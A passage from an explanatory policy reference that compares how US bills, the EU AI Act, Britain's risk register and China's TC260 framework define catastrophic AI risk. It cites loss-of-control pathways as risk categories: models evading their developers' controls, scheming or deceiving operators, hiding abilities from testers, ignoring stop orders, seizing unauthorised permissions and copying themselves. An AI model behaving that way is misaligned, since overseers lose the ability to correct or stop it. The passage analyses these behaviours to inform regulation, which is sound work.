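SB 53 (as reproduced by Counsel Stack) and the FRONTIER Act have nearly the same core definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several things listed in the definition.

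"Foreseeable and material" describes the risk before any harm has happened. A developer does not have to plan for trivial dangers or ones that nobody could have anticipated. Neither text sets a minimum probability, so if tests suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will help someone cause a deadly outbreak, one company could call the risk material and another could disagree.

"Materially contribute" is a lower bar than "cause". If terrorists release a virus, they are the main cause of the harm, but a model that solved their hardest laboratory problem has materially contributed to it. Minor help, such as translating their hotel booking, does not count.

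An event has to meet only one of the thresholds, so $2 billion in damage is enough even if nobody is hurt. Serious injuries count the same as deaths. Both texts require "more than" 50 people, so an event with exactly 50 victims does not qualify. The sponsors' summary of the federal bill, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, however, shortens the threshold to "50+".

All of the harm must arise from a "single incident", a term that neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines. One explosion is clearly one incident, but it is harder to say whether a computer worm that spreads for six months is one incident or thousands.

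The texts differ most in the pathways they list, meaning the ways the model has to be involved. Anthropic's draft is not public, so its column is based on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| Pathway | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with a CBRN weapon | Help that is "not publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon | Creation or release of a biological weapon |
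| Cyberattack | By a model without meaningful human oversight | The same | A cyberattack |
| Other crimes | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight | The same | Not listed |
| Escape from control | Evading its developer or user | The same | Evading its developer's controls |

California's SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, but not code that it writes for human attackers. In the hospital attack described earlier, criminals used a model to find a flaw and write the code. Even if that attack killed thousands of people, it would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless the model had also escaped someone's control. The FRONTIER Act could cover the attack if the code counts as a "cyber weapon." California's omission is hard to justify, because criminals who use AI as a tool are a more familiar danger than a model that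 attacks hospitals unprompted.

"Expert-level" and "not publicly available" also cover different cases. If a model explains a simple but secret step in making a nerve agent, the help fits the federal wording because it is not publicly available. But a company could argue that such simple help is not expert-level.

Both texts exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

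The exclusion for public information does not count other models as public sources, so if two competing models give the same dangerous instructions, neither developer can use the other's model to claim the exclusion. The FRONTIER Act may weaken this protection. Its weapons pathway requires help that is "not publicly available", but it does not rule out other models as public sources. If anyone can download a rival model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available and the pathway does not apply.

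### Four invented events

If a small group uses a frontier model to grow and release a bacterium that makes 60 people seriously ill, the attack meets the threshold even though everyone survives. It would not have met the threshold of 100 people in early drafts of SB 53. If 15 of the 60 had only a mild fever, the remaining 45 serious injuries would be too few to qualify, even though the model did exactly the same things.

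The pathway depends on what help the group got from the model. If the model diagnosed why their cultures kept dying, that is probably expert-level help, and the FRONTIER Act would also apply if the group could not have found the answer elsewhere. If the model summarised a textbook, both texts exclude the case. Anthropic's draft would cover a biological attack, but apparently not a chemical attack with the same number of victims.

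The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 could treat a market crash that destroys only share value differently. If trading agents built on a frontier model all sold at once and shares lost $40 billion in value, the loss would be 40 times the financial threshold, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of property excludes "the loss of value of equity". SB 53 has no such exception and covers intangible property, which includes shares, though lawyers could argue about whether a fall in their price is "damage to, or loss of" property.

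That argument might never reach a court, because the crash fits none of the listed pathways. The agents followed their owners' instructions, committed no crime and did not escape anyone's control. If they had ignored an order to stop trading, California's law might apply, but the federal bill still would not. The federal exception would not cover a crash in the bond market, because it applies only to equity and bonds are debt.

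The exception has a reasonable purpose, because news alone can reduce the value of shares by billions. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that AI-related stocks fell worldwide in September 2026 after industry leaders called for slower development. Without an exception, a speech could cause enough losses to pass the financial threshold. But a crash can also bankrupt pension funds and cut off credit to companies, and the bill treats the loss of share value in such a crash the same way as a one-day fall in technology stocks.

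**Thousands of frauds that total $1 billion.** Suppose criminals in several countries use the same model to clone voices and cheat 20,000 people out of an average of $50,000. The losses total exactly $1 billion, and both texts require more than that. One more victim would push the total past the threshold, but the case would still not qualify because the gangs work separately, so the frauds are not a single incident. People also direct each fraud, and the theft pathway requires a model that acts without meaningful human oversight.

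Suppose instead that one AI agent plans and carries out all the frauds on its own. The frauds would then fit the pathway, because both texts include theft by false pretences. For the same total loss, a prosecutor could argue that one agent with one plan is a single incident, and a defence lawyer could argue that the 20,001 phone calls are separate incidents.

**A lawful military failure.** In a hypothetical case, the US Navy uses a frontier model to identify threats at sea. The model mistakes a ferry for an attacking ship, an officer approves the strike, and 80 civilians die. The deaths meet the threshold, but both texts exclude the case as lawful federal activity. It probably wouldn't fit the pathways either, since a human approved the strike and the model did not evade control.

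The exclusion applies only to the federal government. If an allied navy made the same mistake with the same American model, the developer could not rely on the exclusion, though the pathways could still rule the case out. Governments have other ways to hold their own forces to account, such as military law, and a state legislature has little authority over the Navy. But the definition of catastrophic risk still leaves out lawful military use by the country's own government, where a model's mistake can kill people directly.

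| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, 60 seriously injured | Yes, if the help was expert-level | Yes, if the help was not publicly available | The kind of help |
| Market crash, $40 billion in share value | No | No | No listed pathway; the federal bill also excludes equity losses |
| 20,000 separate frauds | No | No | Separate incidents, directed by people |
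| Lawful naval strike, 80 dead | No | No | Federal activity |

Only the smallest event, measured by victims or dollars lost, could qualify under these definitions. Legislators chose this result because they wanted to regulate a few dangers specific to advanced AI without making developers responsible for every large loss that involves a computer. But a security planner who used the definitions to list the worst things AI could do would miss many of them.

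### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act also sets a standard for how much catastrophic risk is tolerable. "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, the test is:

probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

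Suppose a model is certain to produce $40 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of enabling a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If new tests raise the estimated chance to 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails.

This has the advantage of making someone weigh the two sides explicitly. But the bill does not explain how to value a life, or how many years of benefits to count. It also allows the risk to fall on people who gain nothing from the model. For example, users and shareholders might receive most of the $40 billion, while the people who die in the pandemic may have no connection to the company.

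The test can also leave cheap safeguards unused. Suppose a $10 million filter would cut the chance of the pandemic from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, 500 times its cost. The bill's definition does not require it, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. A better test would compare the benefit of each further safeguard with its cost. According to Rozen, Senate negotiators were debating something closer to this, which was whether to make companies show that they take reasonable precautions against harm.

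The standard applies in full only to "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. They must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The organisation must report at least every six months.

### The power to stop a model

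The bill's strongest power depends on "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a risk is a chance of future harm, a model that carries a catastrophic risk today arguably poses a "present" one, even if the harm is years away. The sponsors probably meant danger that is close at hand, but a court would have to work from the text.

If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary decision that a model poses such a risk, he can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. The order can cover training and internal use as well as public release, and it extends to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.

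This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who breaks an order wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

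No court can review the provisional order before a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for more than six weeks before a judge reviews the order. Anthropic's draft would require a judge to approve any block. Anthropic has an interest in that safeguard, since the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the company's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

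The bill gives the government much less power over dangers that are serious but not imminent. If a verifier finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer must explain within 14 days what it has done or will do in response. The bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that reports honestly but leaves the weakness in place, though Commerce Department rules might require some corrections. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix such weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

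That criticism seems right, because safeguards are easiest to improve before a model is widely used, and once harm is imminent the only remedy may be a shutdown that disrupts every customer. Trahan's November outline would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

### Developers judge first

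The developer decides what counts as dangerous before any verifier or official becomes involved. Under the bill before the US House of Representatives, a large developer's safety plan must identify the "risk thresholds" it uses to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Illinois law has a similar requirement. For example, one company might consider a model dangerous if it helps at least 20% of untrained volunteers complete a key step in making a pathogen, while another might set the threshold at 60%. Only the first company would then consider a model that helped 40% dangerous.

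The FRONTIER Act requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor, but the auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own plan, so a company with lax thresholds can pass by meeting them. Only very large developers also need a verifier who judges whether the plan is good enough. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI development in three years would need only the compliance audit. The Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for safety plans, which could reduce this problem, but the bill does not require it to set the thresholds.

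Opponents of this approach object mainly to the conflict of interest. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. The coalition argued that companies have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. After a December hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Senator Elizabeth Warren similarly said that his conduct showed why Congress could not trust technology companies to regulate themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That hearing concerned his personal conduct, so it is weak evidence about whether AI developers set their safety thresholds honestly.

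The stronger evidence is that companies have an incentive to avoid strict thresholds, which can delay a product while competitors sell theirs. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that companies might weaken their safety programmes to compete unless the law required them to be transparent.

However, developers usually understand their own models best, and detailed tests written into law would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, uses this argument to support having competing verifiers whose methods can change. It is a good argument against fixing tests in a statute, but not against letting an agency set and update the thresholds. Developers could still run the tests and supply the evidence, while the agency would decide how much help with a pathogen is too much, because the people at risk are mostly not the company's customers.

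### A bill with broader harms

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they took part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

The bill's central term is "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also includes scheming, in which a system deceives its operators or hides its aims, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. An attempt counts as an incident, and the definition sets no minimum for casualties or damage.

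This would change some of the results for the invented events. The market crash might qualify as a threat to critical infrastructure, since the US government includes financial services in that category and the bill doesn't specify what kind of property must lose value. The naval strike might count as loss of control if the model had acted outside its operators' rules. The voice frauds would still fit poorly, because ordinary criminals are neither foreign adversaries nor terrorists.

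The broader list can also cover harms that build up over years, which the single-incident rule leaves out. If AI systems eliminated two million jobs over five years, SB 53 would not cover the loss, because it would not come from a single incident and no model would have committed a crime. Under the broader list, it might well count as an erosion of healthy labour markets.

But this breadth makes the term less useful for setting priorities. A scheduling program that weakened competition among taxi firms and a model that helped to build a nuclear weapon could both be described as adverse incidents, and the definition doesn't distinguish them by severity. Developers would also struggle to test for economic harms. A laboratory can measure whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, but it can't measure how the model will affect the labour market, which depends on thousands of employers.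 It would be better to keep the catastrophic category narrow and deal with jobs and competition in separate laws.

### Capable models below the compute line

All of these legal definitions apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. SB 53, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the same number. The count includes later refinement as well as the original training. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic only if it comes from a frontier model. If the model in the biological attack had been trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the risk would fall outside these definitions, even if the attack made the same 60 people ill.

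Distillation and extra computation when a model answers can partly make up for a smaller training run. A model just below the laws' threshold for training computation could therefore be as capable as one above it, but the laws would treat only the one above it as a source of catastrophic risk.

A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and some duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, apply to the company as a whole. But the required safety plan and pre-release public reports cover only its frontier models. For smaller models, the Illinois General Assembly encouraged but did not require developers to report serious incidents. A careful company can voluntarily publish the same safety information about its smaller models, but a less careful one with an equally capable model could publish nothing.

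When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations an "acceptable starting point". In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. These financial conditions would exempt universities and small firms. The framework also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

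Lowering the compute threshold would only delay the point at which capable models fall below it. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so it would fall below Anthropic's proposed threshold early in the third year.

The FRONTIER Act would be even less adaptable. It tells the Commerce Department to choose the threshold that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking improvements in efficiency into account, but it allows the department only to "increase" the threshold. As efficiency improves, smaller models become dangerous, so the threshold would need to fall. The sponsors may have wanted to protect small companies from a regulator that kept extending its reach, but the bill's revenue and spending tests already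 provide most of that protection.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's spending determines which tier of duties it falls into, not whether the bill covers it. A company that spent $20 billion on a series of highly efficient models, each below 10²⁶ operations, would not be covered. A statement in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* nevertheless praises the bill for tying coverage to large investments in AI research.

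Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a rival House bill, uses the cost of training instead. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Training cost still depends on the amount of computation, but it also varies with the price of renting chips. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 9 × 10²⁵ operations take 62.5 million chip-hours and cost $125 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. At $1.50 an hour, the same model would cost about $94 million and fall below the threshold, even though its capabilities had not changed.

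The simplest fix would be to identify companies by their spending, then apply the safety rules to every general-purpose model they consider among their most capable, whatever its size. A developer could still understate a model's abilities, so verifiers would need access to the models it left off its list. This approach would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which was Newsom's worry when he vetoed SB 1047. But it would at least keep the leading developers' best models under the laws that legislators wrote for them.

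## How do Europe, Britain and China draw the line?

The American laws set a minimum number of victims or dollars in damage, then narrow the definition with a list of ways the harm could come about. The European Union instead considers what the most capable models could do to the public, and sets no minimum number of deaths. British planners count deaths, but they score every kind of emergency on the same scale, whether or not AI played a part. China's framework grades an AI application by its setting, its scale and the capability of the underlying system.

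### Systemic risk and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
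- Its effects can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers.

Suppose a leading model can plan the sabotage of water-treatment plants, and 4,000 companies have built it into their products. The risk of sabotage meets all three conditions. An old spam filter that deletes a hospital's emergency messages might also kill someone, but any simple program could make the same mistake, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

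The Act gives no figure for "significant". Its closest indication of scale is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which mention a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city" or an entire community. That wording describes how severe the harm could be but sets no minimum.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and one factor it considers is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let American officials raise theirs but not lower it.

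The Act applies the label "high-risk" to particular uses of AI and "systemic risk" to models, so neither is a higher grade of the other. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, grading students, assessing creditworthiness and acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. A small program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if someone trained it on a laptop. Its provider must then manage its risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. If a company builds the same tool on a frontier model, the company must follow the high-risk rules and the model's developer must follow the systemic-risk rules.

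Most of what this reference calls ordinary AI harm therefore falls under the high-risk rules or other law, such as data protection. Because the high-risk category covers hiring programs, the EU did not have to broaden its definition of large-scale risk to deal with a biased one.

### Four listed risks, and a way to add more

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, turns the Act's definition into a procedure that developers can follow. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

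Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

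The first three resemble the pathways in American law, but the Code also covers a model that makes cyberattacks easier for human criminals, which California's SB 53 leaves out. Manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They start from the five things the Act protects (health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), list the ways their model could harm them, and check each against the conditions in the Act's definition. The Code adds features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. For example, the harm may spread faster than anyone can respond, set off further harms or be hard to reverse, or a few people may be able to cause disproportionate damage.

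A model that can read millions of posts and work out who wrote the anonymous ones would threaten privacy and free expression, which are fundamental rights. The risk depends on advanced capabilities, since older software did the job badly. Any company could build a product on such a model, and nobody can restore a dissident's anonymity once her name is published. A developer that followed the Code would have good reason to add this risk to its assessment.

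A biased hiring tool is a harder case. If thousands of employers use one frontier model to screen applicants and it marks down older women, the harm reaches many people and affects a fundamental right. But much simpler programs discriminate in the same way, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The high-risk rules would still cover the hiring tool.

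Neither of these could count under SB 53. Exposing every anonymous critic in a country need not kill or injure anyone or destroy any property, so it would not count towards the law's thresholds of fifty victims or $1 billion in damage. No legislator has worked out how to convert privacy violations into an equivalent number of deaths. The EU avoids this problem by listing fundamental rights alongside safety and asking whether the effect on either is significant. A threat to life counts on both grounds, because the EU's Charter includes the right to life.

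The drawback is that two competent people can apply the European test and disagree, whereas they would agree on whether an explosion had killed 51 people. As in the American bills, the developer makes the first judgement. It identifies the additional risks and defines the levels of risk it will accept, although the Commission's AI Office can challenge its reasoning. Still, the four compulsory risks limit how much a lax company can leave out. The European Union also treats privacy as a basic right, so a definition that ignored mass surveillance because nobody was physically hurt would suit it poorly.

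### Britain's scale for every emergency

British officials were ranking national emergencies long before frontier AI existed. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of its National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 risks, including pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks. Assessors give each risk two scores, according to the register's companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

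| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | Limited | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | Moderate | 1–5% |
| 4 | Significant | 5–25% |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Above 25% |

The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. An event that causes few deaths can therefore score highly if it stops the water supply or ruins the economy.

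The register's likelihood scores for malicious acts are not directly comparable with its other scores. Assessors look two years ahead for malicious acts and five years ahead for everything else, because malicious threats change faster. A 3% chance of a cyberattack within two years scores 3, but it amounts to about 7% over five years if the danger stays constant. An accident with a 7% chance over five years scores 4, so the attack looks less likely on the register's chart even though the odds are about the same.

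The guide describes a catastrophic impact only in words, as "large numbers of casualties and fatalities, and high economic costs", but press reports give figures. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, which covers an earlier edition, puts the top level at more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, "moderate" means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which leaves "significant" for events in between. If the top figure still applies, the British threshold for a catastrophe is about twenty times the American one in deaths and at least ten times in money.

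Assessors score a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each event, which is the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill and rate the scenario catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%.

The choice of scenario can matter more than the type of danger. In 2026 the UK government raised its rating for the failure of water infrastructure to catastrophic, after further analysis of the effects on essential services. But Infosecurity Magazine reports a moderate score for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, in a scenario where malware disables one water company's systems and recovery takes months. Since losing water is no less harmful when malware is the cause, the difference presumably comes from how much of the country each scenario cuts off.

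This method suits planners, who need a scenario demanding enough to prepare for but not so extreme that no preparation would help. It is less useful for existential risk, because experts disagree about whether an AI system escaping all human control would be a plausible worst case or a highly unlikely extreme. Under the British rule, the scenario would be assessed only if it were judged plausible.

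### AI as a chronic risk

British planners separate acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Only acute risks receive an impact score from 1 to 5. The UK government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a different method in a separate document.

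AI still affects the acute scores. Officials responsible for each risk must show how chronic risks make it worse. The guide gives the example of AI that automates cyberattacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people launch them. A better hacking model should therefore raise the likelihood score of a cyberattack, but it raises the impact score only if it lets attackers do more damage than the existing scenario assumes.

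The division improves on the single-incident rule in American law because it gives slow damage its own category. The accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes would fit well under chronic risks. However, chronic risks are not plotted on the chart, so a minister with one budget for both kinds of risk has to compare them with risks such as floods without a common score.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of the security service MI5 that advises organisations on protecting themselves, also has a scale of harm. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, consulted it for a definition of "severe harm" to use in reviewing Google DeepMind's safety argument. They report that NPSA's risk assessment process has several levels, one of which, "severe", covers a single incident that causes 101 to 1,000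 deaths, thousands of casualties or an economic impact in the billions of pounds. They don't give figures for the other levels.

On that scale, an accident can come close to "severe" or reach it without killing anyone. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. NPSA's guidance, *Protective Security Risk Management*, contains no numerical levels and lets each organisation it advises choose how to combine likelihood and impact.

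### How China classifies and grades AI risks

China's main official scheme comes from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body for cybersecurity that works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It has issued a new version every September since 2024. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains what changed in 2025. The first version had two classes of risk, and 2.0 added a third and a system of grades. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, keeps the three classes:

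- Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment, such as false outputs, poisoned training data and weak safeguards.
- Application risks come from using AI or misusing it, and now include separate entries for AI agents, robots and cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include AI escaping human control.

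The classes sort risks by where they come from, much as the *International AI Safety Report* does. They include some risks that no American or European list of catastrophic risks would. One of the inherent risks is that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, an obvious reference to the United States.

The grades are meant to match safeguards to the danger. SESEC lists five in version 2.0: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reports in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* that version 3.0 also has five grades, with detailed rules for each industry. Both versions base the grade on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. An agent that can switch substations on and off across a province would rank high on all three, even if it had never made a mistake, while an assistant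 that suggests recipes to a thousand people would rank low.

This is a sensible way to decide on precautions, because an operator can apply it before anything goes wrong. The American thresholds can also be applied in advance, but they require forecasting deaths or losses, which is harder than describing a system and what it is used for. The Chinese criteria are less helpful when they conflict, as with an extremely capable model that only a dozen archivists use.

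Loss of control appears in all three classes of risk. As an inherent risk, it means a model taking permissions it was not given, deceiving its testers or refusing instructions. As an application risk, it means an agent launching a cyberattack on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. As a derivative risk, it means AI leaving human control altogether. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2024 framework warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence before these steps and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which remains in 3.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in version 2.0 about both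 loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shīkòng*, is broad. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing, so it uses the everyday meaning, which is that something no longer works as its rules or users intend. By that definition, a warehouse robot that drives into a shelf has lost control. TC260 uses the term both for one faulty machine in a group of robots and for AI agents that escape their operators.

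Version 3.0 also commits its drafters to studying common guidelines for "catastrophic risks" from AI, but that commitment does not specify how large a catastrophe must be. The framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow. They still have a reason to comply, because regulators can use it as a ruler to measure them, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng put it in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

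### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers often use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. The Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) covers both. On the cover of TC260's framework, it becomes "Safety" in the title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The English heading of the first principle uses the phrase "ensure safety", but the Chinese text below it covers threats to individual rights, public interests, national security and human survival.

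The Foreign Ministry's English statements also alternate between "safety" and "security". In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a spokesperson describes an equal emphasis on "AI development and security", then promises AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". Britain signalled a change of emphasis when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but that change is lost if a translator uses *ānquán* for both words.

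The Chinese word also covers politics. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article listing six AI risks, summarised in 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. The first was the use of deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which Chen called a threat to political, institutional and ideological *ānquán*. Cyberattacks came second. If a Western diplomat signed a joint statement on "AI safety" with loss of control over AI models in mind, the Chinese text could also cover criticism of the Communist Party.

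This ambiguity in translation is a good reason to distrust headlines and titles, but it matters less in the detailed entries. TC260's description of a model that hides its abilities from testers, for example, is clear in both Chinese and English. Negotiators could avoid most of the confusion by naming the event they want to prevent instead of using the broad word.

### An AI-assisted power cut

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to find a flaw in a regional electricity network and write code that shuts it down for three winter days. Eighty people die, some from the cold and others because medical equipment fails at home, and the damage comes to £600 million. The death toll passes the American threshold of fifty victims, but the attack does not meet SB 53's criteria for how the harm is caused, because people directed it.

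The table adds two variations with the same number of deaths.

| Event, with 80 deaths | EU | British register | NPSA | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a frontier model to cut regional power; £600 million | Systemic risk: cyber offence | Deaths and cost no higher than moderate | Below "severe" | Application risk: cyberattack |
| The same attack stops the national grid; £20 billion | The same | Catastrophic | "Severe" or above | The same class, on a larger scale |
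| The network's own simple AI safety program fails; £600 million | High-risk use | As in the first row | Below "severe" | Inherent risk: unreliable algorithm |

In the EU, the category does not depend on the number of deaths. The developer should have assessed the risk of cyberattacks on infrastructure before releasing the model, and would have had the same duty if nobody had died. Reporting a serious incident afterwards is a separate obligation. If the network's own program fails and causes the same deaths and damage, the systemic-risk rules do not apply, because the program is not an advanced general-purpose model.

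British assessors would do almost the reverse and give the regional attack and the program failure much the same impact score, because the hospitals lose power to the same extent in both. The score would rise if the harm to essential services were worse than the deaths suggest, and it would reach the top if the whole grid failed. The guide rates a national power outage as catastrophic because it can quickly bring down water, communications and transport too. Professional Security, a trade magazine, describes a worst case in which a cyberattack causes such an outage and everyone without a backup generator loses power at once. On the NPSA's scale, the regional attack falls 21 deaths short of "severe", though 2,000 injuries would be enough to qualify.

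The Chinese criteria suggest a high grade for AI that runs a power network, because so many people depend on the network. They are harder to apply to criminals who use a model for cyberattacks. Criminals are unlikely to grade their own use, so the developer would have to do it without knowing whether they meant to attack a power network or a small business's website.

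## When does an AI danger count as a national security matter?

Laws on catastrophic risk focus on how much harm an AI system could do. Security officials are more likely to consider whether a danger weakens the state's ability to defend itself and whether a rival gains from it. A danger often meets both tests, as an engineered pathogen or an attack on the power network would, but it can meet one without the other.

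If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American AI model, most governments would treat the theft as a serious breach of national security. The weights are the billions of learned numbers that let anyone with enough chips run the model. The company would still have its own copy, but a rival state would now have a tool that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and could study it for weaknesses. Nobody would be hurt, so the theft would not be a catastrophe by any definition that counts deaths.

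Suppose that AI trading agents at several banks, none of them hacked, all sell government bonds on the same morning because they misread the same news. Pension funds fail, and within weeks hospitals cannot pay their suppliers. On Drexel and Withers's ladder, this would be a catastrophe if the national government lost control of the crisis, but the central bank and the finance ministry would handle the first days. Security agencies would probably step in only if someone suspected foreign sabotage, or if the government could no longer pay its armed forces.

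When officials class a danger as a national security matter, intelligence agencies can lead the response, evidence can become secret, and the executive can use powers that courts rarely review. Since 2023, the US executive branch has increasingly treated AI as a national security matter, while its main orders have come to list fewer dangers.

### The 2023 order's three examples

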